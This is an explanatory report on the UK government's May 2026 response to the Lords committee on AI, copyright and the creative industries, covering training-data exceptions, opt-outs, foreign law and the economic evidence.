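# The UK government's response to the Lords committee report on AI, copyright and the creative industries (May 2026)

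## How the dispute over AI training and copyright led to the response

On 15 May 2026, the UK government published its *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026) (the Response), which concerns the use of books, music, pictures and other copyright works to build artificial intelligence. *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) had appeared ten weeks earlier. In it, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, urged ministers to keep copyright strong and to make licensing the normal way for AI companies to obtain creative work.

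Ministers had no current plans to amend copyright law, the law firm Berry Smith noted in *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes them as saying they would not do so "unless or until" they were confident that a reform would meet their objectives for the economy and for UK citizens. Instead, they promised further work in four areas, all already announced in March: AI imitations of real people, labels for AI-generated content, creators' control of their work online, and help for small creative organisations.

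### Why training involves copyright

A generative AI system produces text, images, sound or video at a user's request. To build one, a developer first gathers an enormous amount of material made by people. Programs called crawlers find web pages, and other programs copy the contents into a database, a process called scraping. The developer may also obtain material under licence. The developer then cleans the data by removing duplicates and unwanted content, and converts the rest into a form that software can handle. Text is usually converted into numbers that represent words or parts of words.

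Training begins only then. A language model receives the beginning of a sentence and predicts the next word; an image model receives a picture overlaid with random noise and predicts the noise. After each attempt, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that its output depends on, so that the next prediction is slightly closer. The most advanced models need billions of items, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ministers laid before Parliament on 18 March 2026 (the March report). The trained model is a very large set of numbers rather than a library of the works used to train it, although it can memorise and later reproduce a passage or picture that appears often enough in the training data.

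Most of the copying happens before the data reaches the model. A developer has to download a photograph before any software can analyse it, and cleaning the data can produce more copies, some of which last only moments. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to these copies because it covers copies in any form or medium.

Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a qualifying work. It gives the rightsholder (the person or company that owns the copyright, who may not be the creator) the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute it, perform it or put it online. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts and ideas, so a journalist may report another journalist's findings in different words. Copying all or a substantial part of a work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception in the statute allows copying for that purpose.

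The exception closest to AI training is section 29A of the 1988 Act, which dates from 2014. It covers text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data for patterns, which usually requires copying the material. The copying must be only for non-commercial research, and the researcher must have lawful access to the work and acknowledge the source where practicable. A scientist whose university subscribes to a set of journals can therefore copy the articles and run software over them. The exception does not cover a company training a model that it intends to sell. A second exception, section 28A, allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technological process and have no independent economic significance, such as those a web browser makes to display a page. Some developers have cited both exceptions.

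When the Committee reported in March 2026, no UK court had decided whether training on unlicensed works infringes copyright. A UK ruling would not cover every developer anyway, because copying is governed by the law of the country where it takes place. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Rightsholders complained that they could not find out whether developers had copied their work, and so could not enforce rights they believed they had. Developers complained of legal risk, which most affects small British firms that cannot easily move their training abroad.

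### The consultation of December 2024

UK governments had been trying to settle the dispute over AI training and copyright since 2021, when the Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, first consulted on AI. In 2022 it proposed a copyright exception allowing text and data mining (TDM) for any purpose. Ministers then abandoned the proposal and set up a working group to write a voluntary code of practice by the summer of 2023, but the group could not agree on one.

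The next attempt began on 17 December 2024, when the UK government published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation paper open for replies until 25 February 2025. Ministers wrote in the foreword that "this status quo cannot continue." They had three aims: rightsholders should control the use of their works and be able to charge for it, developers should have easy and lawful access to large volumes of online material, and both should know more about what goes into a model. The first two aims are in tension, and each of the paper's four options balances them differently.

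- **Option 0** was to leave the law alone. Ministers thought this would prolong the uncertainty for everybody and expose new and small AI firms to the most risk.
- **Option 1** was to require a licence in every case. A firm could not escape the requirement by training abroad and then offering its service in the UK. Ministers accepted that this would give creators a clear route to payment, but they expected it to drive AI development away and feared that some of the most capable models would never reach British users.
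- **Option 2** was a broad exception for data mining, commercial training included, with few or no restrictions. Developers would gain most from it. Rightsholders would lose both control and payment, and ministers doubted whether it would fit the UK's treaty obligations.
- **Option 3** was an exception for data mining with an opt-out. Developers could train on anything to which they had lawful access unless the rightsholder had expressly reserved the rights, and they would have to disclose more about their training material.

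Ministers preferred option 3 because only it seemed able to meet all three aims. They expected a news publisher, for example, to reserve the rights in everything it published, using a signal that crawlers could read, and then sell licences to AI companies that wanted the material. Developers would use unreserved material, mostly of lower value, without asking. The European Union already had a similar rule, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, so many companies were used to it. Ministers acknowledged in the paper that practice in the EU was inconsistent on what counted as a valid reservation, that it was unclear whether the rule had led to more licensing there, and that the available tools did not meet many rightsholders' needs. They promised not to introduce the exception without working opt-outs and transparency measures.

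The UK government received about 11,500 replies, about 10,100 through its online survey and 1,400 by email. Around eighty officials read them, without AI or other automated tools. The government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement published that December, reported that 88% of online replies supported requiring licences in all cases, 7% no change, 3% the option ministers had preferred and 0.5% the broad exception. When officials later added the preferences they could find in the emails, support for licences in all cases fell to 81%, support for no change rose to 10%, and support for the ministers' preferred option stayed at 3%.

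The government cautioned that these figures partly reflected the large number of individual creators and creative businesses among those who replied, and that more than 3,000 replies followed templates that campaigning organisations had circulated. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 3 or option 2. The caution is fair because people chose whether to take part. The 88% therefore reflects how many opponents of the plan felt strongly enough to write in, and is a poor guide to opinion in the country or even across the two industries.

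Many of the 88% who chose option 1 told the government that copyright law was fine as it stood and that they wanted help enforcing it, above all through disclosure of what developers had used. The 88% therefore can't be read as a demand for stricter law. These respondents' view of the law itself was close to that of the 7% who chose option 0.

Option 3 was a compromise with little support on either side, which damaged it more than the headcount did. Creative businesses rejected it because they thought opting out would be impractical, especially for individuals, and because they objected in principle to a system that presumes consent. Several developers of large models opposed it because they expected opting out to become easy and therefore common, which would leave too little material for the exception to be worth having. Its remaining supporters, including the trade body techUK on behalf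 of some of its members, tended to describe it as a minimum or ask for changes.

### The Kidron amendments and the "reset"

In January 2025, while the consultation was open, Baroness Kidron proposed amendments in the House of Lords to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. They would have reinforced the application of existing copyright law to AI models and required developers to be open about which copyright works they had used in training. Members from across the House supported her. In May, more than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries wrote to the Prime Minister in favour of the amendments. In an open letter dated the same day, AI founders, investors and some academics called the amendments "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI".

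Sir Chris Bryant, a minister in both the culture and science departments, told the House of Commons that the government wanted "genuine transparency about what is used in training AI" but that a data bill was the wrong way to achieve it. Parliament eventually passed the bill without the amendments. Ministers conceded a set of reporting duties to get it passed, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explained in *Unfinished works* (2026).

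Those duties are in sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 135 required an assessment of the economic impact of each of the four options. Section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI, with proposals under five headings:

- technical measures for controlling the use of works;
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data;
- disclosure by developers;
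- licensing;
- enforcement.

Ministers had to consider AI systems developed abroad as well as in the UK, and the effects on individuals and on both small and large businesses. They had nine months to publish both documents, and section 137 required them to report on progress in the meantime. Baroness Kidron's supporters had wanted the law to impose a disclosure duty on AI companies. The Act instead required ministers to write about disclosure, and they could meet that requirement by proposing to keep monitoring the problem.

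Meanwhile, the government stopped backing its own proposal. The science and culture secretaries met representatives of the creative, media and AI sectors three times between July and September 2025. In September, the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, told a committee of MPs that the government no longer had a preferred option. Liz Kendall, the Science Secretary, later told the Lords Committee that this was a "reset moment" and that ministers were "genuinely consulting to try and find a way forward".

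Ministers were still early in that process when the progress statement was published on 15 December 2025. It gave the consultation results and described four working groups, with more than fifty expert members in total, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creatives. Each group had met once, no earlier than 24 November, and three months remained before the statutory deadline. In the UK government's accompanying *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ministers stressed that many countries were struggling with the question and that there was no clear consensus on the answer.

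### The Committee's inquiry

The Communications and Digital Committee, a cross-party group of peers chaired by Baroness Keeley, opened its inquiry on 3 November 2025 to feed into this work before the deadline. It had already examined AI and copyright several times and kept the new inquiry short. It received 29 written submissions in one month and questioned 21 witnesses in seven oral sessions. The witnesses included rightsholders' organisations, technology companies and trade bodies, academics and the two secretaries of state. Most of the testimony came from people with a stake in the outcome. The Committee acknowledged that it did not expect to find straightforward solutions in the time it had.

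The summary of the Committee's report opens with a choice between "two futures". In the first, the UK becomes a home for AI built on licensed content. Commercial developers get permission to use British work and pay for it, so they can offer their models without fear of legal liability, while the UK concentrates on developing models whose training data outsiders can scrutinise. In the second, the UK drifts into accepting large-scale unlicensed use and comes to depend on opaque models trained overseas, with a few US firms taking most of the benefit. The Committee wrote that "only the first path is compatible with the UK's long-term interests".

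This states clearly what the Committee wanted, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The first future depends on developers who can train abroad choosing to take British licences anyway, and the government had argued in its consultation paper that a strict licensing rule might not increase licensing at all. The Committee made a stronger case when it asked what the UK would gain by weakening copyright. It had found only limited evidence that doing so would significantly expand the AI sector, while the harm to rightsholders was predictable, since developers have little reason to pay for works they can legally use without a licence.

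In its main recommendations, the Committee therefore asked ministers to rule out a commercial TDM exception with an opt-out, to make transparency about training data a statutory obligation, and to protect people against unauthorised digital replicas, which are AI-generated imitations of a real person's face, voice or performance. It also wanted the government to support a licensing market, technical standards and domestically governed AI models. It gave the government twelve months to publish a final decision on AI and copyright, and asked it to use its March publication to set out the steps and timetable for reaching that decision.

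### The March report and the Response

The March report came twelve days later, together with the economic impact assessment. It covers the four options and the five statutory headings, as well as two other subjects from the consultation, digital replicas and works that a computer generates without a human author. Ministers confirmed that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but did not rule one out. They cited opposition in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and unresolved developments elsewhere, including more than seventy reported copyright cases in the US courts. Their clearest proposal to change copyright law, which did not concern training, was to abolish the special protection that the UK has given to wholly computer-generated works since 1988.

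The UK government's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), a shorter ministerial statement issued the same day, set out three commitments. The government would do what was right for the whole British economy, including both the creative industries and the AI sector. It would help creatives control how others use their work. It would also unlock the potential of AI-driven innovation and secure "sovereign capability", meaning less dependence on a few foreign firms. The commitments do not rank these interests, so they give little guidance on what ministers would do when a creator's control conflicts with a developer's access. Ministers also rejected "any suggestion that we must choose" between the two sectors. The Committee had asked them to choose a rule rather than a sector, since both sectors thrive in the first of the two futures it described.

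The statement also listed the four areas of work to which the Response would return:

- a consultation on digital replicas, to open in the summer of 2026;
- a taskforce on best practice for labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn;
- a review of the mechanisms by which creators can control their works online, including best practice on disclosing training material, with no date;
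- a working group on whether government should help independent and smaller creative organisations to license their content, also with no date.

Ministers named no date for a final decision on copyright. By then the Committee was waiting for a formal reply to its own report. A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament who investigate an area of policy. It can take evidence and make recommendations, but it cannot oblige ministers to adopt them. The UK government has undertaken to respond to most committee reports within two months, and in its response it states its position on each recommendation. The response does not change the law, but it has political weight because the committee and others can hold ministers to what they wrote.

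The two months from 6 March ended on 6 May, and the Committee published the Response nine days later. The government may not have caused this slight delay, since Parliament's public record does not show when the Committee received the document.

The law firm Wiggin observed in *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* that such replies are "rarely revelatory", and the timing made this one even less likely to contain anything new. The Committee had planned its report around the subjects on which the Act obliged ministers to publish, so almost every recommendation concerned a question that the government had answered at length on 18 March. The Response came only eight weeks later, before any of the four pieces of work was complete. Slaughter and May credited it with making the government's next steps and timelines a little clearer, and mentioned the summer consultation and the autumn interim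 report, but the ministerial statement of March had already given both dates. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Baroness Keeley welcomed the Response for confirming what the government had "set out in March", then pressed for the commitments that it still lacked.

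## Whether AI developers may train on works without permission

The first commitment Baroness Keeley found missing was about copyright law. The Committee had asked ministers to rule out any change to the 1988 Act that would remove the incentive to license works for AI training. It had also asked for a final decision on AI and copyright within twelve months and, in the meantime, a public statement that ministers would not propose a commercial TDM exception with an opt-out. Australia's government made a similar statement in October 2025.

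The request about incentives is broader than the one about the opt-out, because ministers could promise never to introduce option 3 and still introduce another exception that left developers with just as little reason to pay.

### The Committee's legal argument

Developers make copies of works when they gather and prepare training data. The Committee concluded that making and processing copies on a large scale "may therefore be characterised as reproduction", even if the finished model contains nothing a person could read and produces only new material. Dr Hayleigh Bosher, a specialist in intellectual property law at Brunel, told the inquiry that how someone makes a copy matters little if they had no permission. Dr Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex thought that building a training dataset would involve copying a work "in almost every case".

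The Committee rejected the comparison between training and human learning. Technology witnesses had argued that a machine that learns from existing works infringes copyright no more than a novelist who has learned from reading hundreds of other novels. Guadamuz granted that the comparison had "intuitive appeal" but did not think it could support a legal argument. The US Copyright Office had rejected it in 2025 because people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect digital copies and yields models that can produce competing works at "superhuman speed and scale". The comparison is a better argument for changing the law than for reading current law as permitting training, because a novelist can read novels without copying them.

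If training involves copying, it needs either a licence or an exception. Developers have cited two exceptions. The exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, and Bosher did not think that large-scale training met the conditions of the exception for temporary copies. She added that the government would not have considered creating a new exception if either of these already allowed commercial training.

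The Committee drew a similar inference from technology companies' consistent requests for a broad exception so that more training could take place in the UK. If the companies thought the existing exceptions clearly covered training, it reasoned, they would not need another. It concluded that their real uncertainty was whether their practices would survive a legal challenge, and that they wanted to reduce that risk by weakening copyright.

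This is the weakest step in the argument, because a company would want a statute even if it thought it had an 80% chance of winning in court. It would still have a one-in-five chance of losing, and the sums can be very large. The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a US claim over pirated books. The UK government's 2024 consultation paper also gave companies grounds for doubt by describing the application of copyright law to training as "disputed". The same inference could count against the creative industries. Their representatives told the Committee that the law was "absolutely clear" in their favour, yet many of them had campaigned for amendments to reinforce it. It would be unfair to treat that campaign as an admission that the law was against them.

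So the industry's lobbying is weak evidence of whether training is lawful. But the Committee was right that a request for an exception is not a neutral request for clarity. Parliament could also end the uncertainty by stating that commercial training always needs a licence. An exception would end it in the developers' favour, and rightsholders would lose whatever chance they now have of winning in court.

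A court may eventually decide whether AI developers need permission to train on works. Getty Images dropped the part of its case against Stability AI that concerned training in the UK. The appeal that followed in November 2026 will leave some questions open, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### The technology companies' case for an exception

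Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several trade bodies supported a commercial exception in their evidence to the Committee, with or without an opt-out. Their arguments concerned both the nature of training and the UK's prospects.

Google, Meta and a technology trade body argued that no single work matters much in training. Google wrote that a model relies on the total collection and does not need any particular item. Meta said training extracts "non-expressive data and grammatical patterns" and that no individual work materially influences the result. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade body, said any one piece of content contributes "in effect, zero", and argued that material with no identifiable value of its own should not need a separate licence. He would keep licensing for copyright material that appears in a model's outputs and for "distinctive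 datasets".

Finding and paying the owners of billions of web pages one by one would cost far more than most of the pages are worth. But although each work contributes very little, together they make up everything the model was trained on. These points therefore support cheap licences that cover many works at once at least as much as they support free use.

Roxanne Carter of Google told the Committee that developers should be free to train on whatever is freely available on the web, because AI systems exist to "produce wholly new content" and not to retrieve old works. The Committee replied that several Google products, including Gemini and AI Overviews, do retrieve web pages and summarise them when a user asks a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The reply is accurate about the products but does not refute Carter's argument about training. Retrieval involves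 a separate act of copying, and the law could require a licence for it while allowing training without one.

Industry representatives argued that copyright law was holding back AI development in the UK. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition called the copyright framework a "ceiling to our ambition" because public money for AI, cheaper energy and easier planning rules would not be enough if start-ups could not get the data they needed. Google warned that without a copyright exception, companies of all sizes would find it harder to train models in the UK. Antony Walker of techUK considered copyright about as important a barrier as energy prices and access to capital. The UK government accepted part of this argument in the March report, saying it expected permissive copyright laws, along with other factors, to attract model development. The Committee did not think the companies had shown that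 copyright was the main constraint on investment.

The Committee weighed the benefits the companies hoped for against the harm creators were already reporting, such as lost commissions and falling income. It concluded that nobody had made the case for a new exception.

Someone can accept the Committee's reading of the law and still want the law to change. Guadamuz, for example, thought that unlicensed training could infringe copyright, but the Committee listed him among the witnesses who supported some form of broad commercial exception.

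### The government's answer

In the Response, ministers repeated that they had no preferred option and would not reform copyright "unless or until" they were confident of the result. They also wanted more evidence, including on how developments abroad might affect the UK. Slaughter and May noted that ministers did not promise to rule out an exception.

The government moved closer to the Committee's view of what the law already requires. It wrote that developers "must seek permission and acquire licences" unless they can show that an existing exception applies. In 2024 ministers had stressed how uncertain the law was. The new wording puts the burden on developers but leaves open whether any exception applies to training.

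Ministers no longer prefer option 3, but they have not ruled it out. Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, had told the Committee that opting out raised problems "which we do not currently know how to surmount", and that there was no workable proposal. If the technical tools improved, or if US courts sided with developers, ministers could return to option 3 without breaking a promise.

Lawyers have disagreed about which options the government ruled out. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), read the March report as shelving option 3, an exception with an opt-out, and ruling out option 2, a broad exception with few or no restrictions. Slaughter and May, writing after the Response, found that the government had not explicitly ruled out a broad exception, and Lewis Silkin pointed out that an exception with an opt-out was also still possible.

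While the option remains open, developers have little reason to buy licences for something that Parliament may soon make free. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society, which licenses visual art, told the Committee that many image-generation companies approached with offers of licences had replied, in effect, "let's just wait and see" what the government decides. As Lewis Silkin noted, the government acknowledged in the March report that the UK's uncertain legal position was one factor affecting the growth of licensing.

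Some witnesses did support delay. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a research body, saw a "real risk" that hasty reform would have unintended effects, and Dr Alina Trapova of University College London urged policymakers to "slow down". Those are good reasons not to legislate yet, but they do not explain why ministers could not follow Australia. The Australian government ruled out a broad TDM exception, in order to give its creators certainty, and carried on studying other reforms. Its advisory group was to examine three of them:

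- a paid collective licensing scheme for AI;
- clearer rules on copyright in AI-generated material;
- a cheaper way to enforce existing rights, possibly through a small claims forum.

A similar statement by the UK government would not have bound later governments. An earlier government dropped its plan for a broad copyright exception, and its successor proposed a new exception in December 2024. But clearly ruling out an exception would have given developers less reason to delay buying licences.

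### The twelve-month deadline

The government almost certainly did not accept the Committee's request for a decision within twelve months. In its summary of 22 May 2026, the Society for Computers and Law, a professional body for technology lawyers, reported that the government answered the request by saying it had no preferred option and would monitor developments abroad. Wiggin listed the work that ministers had promised, as did the law firm Walker Morris in *Creative Industries under threat* (2026), and neither list includes a date for a decision on copyright. The words "unless or until" are also hard to reconcile with a fixed date.

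The government may have decided against the Committee's twelve-month timetable before the Committee asked for it. On 6 March 2026, the day the Committee published its report, the *Financial Times* reported that ministers intended to delay a decision on reform until 2027. A government spokesperson did not directly address this when Pinsent Masons asked for confirmation. A decision in early 2027 could still meet the Committee's timetable, which runs until 6 March 2027. But there was little sign of one by 13 October 2026, when Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, told a minister in her letter *AI and copyright* (2026) that the government "has yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take".

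### An exception for commercial research

In her statement on the Response, Baroness Keeley also asked ministers to rule out "proposals for a new commercial research exception". Ministers had written in March that they would consider approaches other than the four in the consultation, which could include such an exception.

Section 29A allows data mining only for non-commercial research. Google and Microsoft told the Committee that commercial and non-commercial research had become hard to separate, because universities, public bodies and companies now develop AI together and often hope to sell the result. CREATe, a research centre on copyright at the University of Glasgow, called the exception narrow and said that it made research and development in the UK risky. It proposed extending section 29A to all research and development "before market entry". A start-up could then copy works, train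 a model on them and test it without permission. It would have to disclose its sources and obtain licences only when it brought a product to market. This would appeal to small firms, because they would not have to pay for works used in the many experiments that never become products.

The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, objected strongly to the proposal. It said the present limits prevent research collections from being used indirectly for commercial training, and called the difficulty they cause for partnerships with companies a "feature, not a bug". It argued that the proposal would mostly benefit large developers by letting them train without consent at the stage when rightsholders have the most bargaining power. It also doubted that publishers could police a boundary as vague as "market entry". The Committee was not persuaded that the change was necessary or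 desirable.

Requiring payment at launch might favour rightsholders, because a company that has spent heavily on a model and cannot launch it without licences is in a weak bargaining position. But rightsholders would have to know that the model was trained on their works, and at present they usually cannot find out. A developer also cannot easily remove a work from a finished model if the owner refuses permission. Keeley's objection that such an exception would remove the incentive to license is therefore strongest against a version with no duties at launch. CREATe's version includes such duties, so the strength of the objection to it depends on whether anyone could enforce them.

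### The European Union

Ministers said they were waiting partly to see what happened abroad. This makes some sense, because the effect of a British rule depends on the rules in other countries where large developers could train their models instead.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone to mine works for any purpose, including commercial training, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not reserved the rights. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Article 4 was the model for option 3.

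Few of those who gave evidence to the Committee praised the EU's opt-out system. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition said that it had "failed to support a strong licensing market". OpenAI, which wanted a commercial exception in the UK, described "significant implementation challenges" because rightsholders reserve their rights in so many ways that developers may struggle to tell which works they cannot use. The European Commission is reconsidering the system, which the UK would have copied if it had adopted option 3 in 2025. By May 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the Commission had called for evidence for a review of the directive and for possible changes to copyright law in response to AI. It was also consulting on technical protocols for opting out.

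The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is considering how the directive applies to generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and a Budapest court referred questions about EU law to the Court of Justice. It is the first generative AI case to reach the Court, as Fernández Carballo noted in *Beyond AI News Summaries* (2026). The Court received the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule, but the judges do not have to follow it.

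Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He thought that training involves reproducing protected works, which supports the first step of the Committee's argument. But he read the EU's TDM exception as covering those reproductions.

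Szpunar then checked this reading against the three-step test, a limit on copyright exceptions in several international treaties, some of which also apply to the UK. Under the test, an exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. He found that the test did not require a narrower reading. If the judges agree, opponents of option 3 will find it harder to argue that it would break the UK's treaty obligations. The reasoning would help supporters of option 2 less, because rightsholders can opt out of the European exception.

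Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the use of articles to answer users' questions, the part of the case that he thought the Court should decide. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) led with his warning that this use may breach copyright rules. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) identified the two ways as scraping past a paywall and giving an answer that both follows an article's wording and lets readers skip the article. Anyone may still use the facts in an article. The Court had not ruled by late November, and its judgment will not bind British courts because the UK has left the EU.

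### India, Japan and the United States

In a working paper of December 2025, which the UK government described in the March report, officials in India proposed letting developers train on any work to which they had lawful access. Rightsholders could not refuse or hold out for a better price, but developers would have to pay for a compulsory licence. A government agency would collect the money and pass it to rightsholders through collective management organisations, which license works for many rightsholders at once.

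Japan already allows data mining without payment if the user does not intend anyone to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work" and the mining does not unreasonably harm rightsholders. Under official guidance, this exception does not cover datasets sold for analysis or material that its owner has protected with technical measures.

The United States matters most to ministers because so many large models come from there. It has no TDM exception. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case after weighing four factors:

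- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it transforms the original;
- the nature of the work;
- how much of the work the defendant used;
- the effect on the market for the work.

The last factor is the biggest problem for developers whose models compete with the people whose work they copied. The source of the copies also matters. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held that training on books could be fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

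That ruling did not settle the law for other courts. In March 2026 the UK government still described the fair use questions as unsettled, and most of the US copyright cases over AI depend on them. Ministers have good reason to follow the outcome. If American courts broadly accept unlicensed training, developers will have little reason to move training to the UK unless the UK has an exception. If the courts reject it, a UK exception would attract more training, but British rightsholders would lose a claim that American rightsholders had just won.

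## The economic evidence on changing copyright law

Ministers have said they will change copyright law only when they are confident of the economic result. In March 2026 the UK government described its evidence on how copyright affects AI in the UK as "limited and uncertain". It did not know whether reform would bring in much investment, or how much the country would gain if it did.

### The size of the two sectors

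The Committee compared the size of the creative industries with that of the AI sector. In 2023 the creative industries employed 2.4 million people and contributed £124 billion in gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what a sector produces minus the goods and services it uses up. The AI sector employed about 86,000 people in 2024 and contributed £11.8 billion, of which "dedicated AI firms" accounted for £2.2 billion. The Committee thought it would be "a poor bet" to sacrifice creative capacity for speculative gains from AI.

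The totals for the creative industries and the AI sector overlap. In its March impact assessment, the UK government put the creative industries at £146 billion in 2024, but £62 billion of that came from software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. Without that category, the creative industries total £84 billion, still about seven times the AI sector.

The AI total is also fairly uncertain. It comes from the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which covers more than 5,800 companies, including many whose main business is not AI. The sector's GVA more than doubled in a year, but Computer Weekly reported that the revenue of dedicated AI companies rose by only 9%. Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta contributed most to the estimated growth.

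Better totals would not settle the question, because it depends on how much a change in the law would alter each sector's output, not on how large each sector is. Suppose that, compared with keeping the present law, an exception for AI training changed GVA in 2030 by ΔA in AI development, ΔU in the rest of the economy through the use of AI, and ΔC in the creative industries. The exception would raise national output only if ΔA + ΔU + ΔC were greater than zero.

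The sizes of the sectors have some bearing on this. A 1% loss across the creative industries, excluding software, would cost about £840 million a year, and the AI sector would have to grow by an extra 7% to offset it. But the sizes don't show whether an exception would cost the creative industries 1%, 10% or nothing.

The effect on the UK economy also depends on whether the AI firms that stop paying are British or foreign. If a British firm no longer has to pay a British publisher, the publisher's loss is the firm's gain, and the country saves the cost of negotiating a licence. The UK loses the money if the firm is American. Officials expected foreign firms to keep most of the licence income that British rightsholders would lose under a broad exception.

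### The government's impact assessment

The Committee had welcomed the forthcoming impact assessment as "an essential basis" for any decision. The document the government published did not estimate in pounds what any option would cost or bring in, and it did not name a preferred option. Officials said the evidence and the international context were changing too quickly to provide these. If ministers bring forward a bill, they will have to publish a full assessment with it.

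Officials instead worked out the likely direction of each effect, starting from two scenarios in which UK law stays the same. In the first, developers keep training in permissive countries and pay little for works on the open web. In the second, court rulings, foreign legislation or better blocking tools push them to buy more licences.

The choice between these baselines affects the assessment more than almost anything else. Under the first, a British exception would change little because rightsholders have little licence income to lose. Under the second, as with a defeat for developers in the US courts, both the gain to AI and the loss to rightsholders would be larger.

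Officials saw the widest range of possible outcomes for Option 1, which would require licences in all cases. Rightsholders might earn more, and the creative industries might grow faster. But if developers kept their best models out of the UK, as Meta did in the EU with a version of its Llama model in 2024, every business that uses AI would suffer, including creative firms. To judge how likely developers are to withhold models, officials would need to know how licensing costs compare with what developers earn in the UK, but they had little evidence on this.

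For option 2, the broad exception, officials assumed a rule like Singapore's, under which developers need lawful access to a work but rightsholders cannot opt out. They judged this the best option for AI developers and the worst for creative investment, but were unsure how large either effect would be. They thought a frontier model could "in theory" be trained in Britain if other barriers, such as energy costs, also came down.

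Option 3 would work like option 2 if few rightsholders opted out, and would be close to the present law if most did. It would also have the highest compliance costs for rightsholders, who would have to mark their works and then check whether crawlers respected the marks. Those costs would fall hardest on small businesses, and 93% of creative firms have fewer than ten employees.

### What the £55 billion to £140 billion measures

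The largest number in the UK government's assessment is its estimate that using AI across the whole economy could add between £55 billion and £140 billion to GVA in 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had estimated that AI adoption could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth, and officials converted this into pounds. They called the estimates highly uncertain. Chambers' *What now for creatives, rightsholders and AI businesses in the UK* describes the range simply as what "AI could add", which is easy to misread because it leaves out that the gain comes from using AI across the whole economy.

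That calculation does not depend on models being trained in Britain. An insurer that uses AI to handle claims faster gets the same benefit from a model trained in Texas. The figure therefore does not measure what the UK would gain from a copyright exception or lose without one.

A second range, £20 billion to £90 billion, is for the AI sector itself in 2030. Officials started from the sector's 2024 figure of £11.8 billion and assumed growth of between 10% and 40% a year, based on earlier technologies from railways to mobile phones. This calculation does not account for copyright either.

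Copyright could still have a small effect on AI adoption. About 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright-related legal risks had prevented or delayed their use of AI. In the government's research, the main obstacles were that firms saw no need for AI or lacked the skills. Microsoft commissioned a survey in which 39% of firms already mining text and data named legal risk as a barrier to further adoption, but that figure includes risks unrelated to copyright.

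However, even a small effect on AI adoption could matter, because the projected gain is so large. If copyright prevented just 1% of that gain, the cost would be between £550 million and £1.4 billion a year, similar to a 1% loss in the creative industries outside software. This is probably the best economic argument for an exception. It is weakest for off-the-shelf products trained abroad, which British firms can already buy.

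The projected gain may be too high. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the US, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year, which is near the bottom of the OECD's range. Their forecasts may be wrong, and the survey came before most of the models released in 2026.

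### The losses creators report

The evidence that AI harms creators comes mainly from surveys. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers told the Committee that more than 58% of photographers surveyed had already lost work to generative AI. The Society of Authors reported that AI had reduced the earnings of 86% of authors, and that 57% no longer considered writing a sustainable career. The Independent Society of Musicians estimated that musicians faced income cuts of 40% to 50% as they lost commissions.

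These figures are alarming, but they are not good measurements. They come from organisations that campaign for creators, and the Committee gave the percentages without the number of people surveyed. People who have lost work have more reason than others to fill in a survey about it, and they may not know why a client stopped hiring them.

Two results that the UK government cited on a related question show how much the choice of survey matters. In the Independent Society of Musicians' report, 99% of creators said that developers had scraped their work without consent. In a survey by a body that collects payments for artists, 22% said that their work had been used for AI training and 63% were unsure. Developers rarely disclose what they copied, so one would expect most respondents to be unsure.

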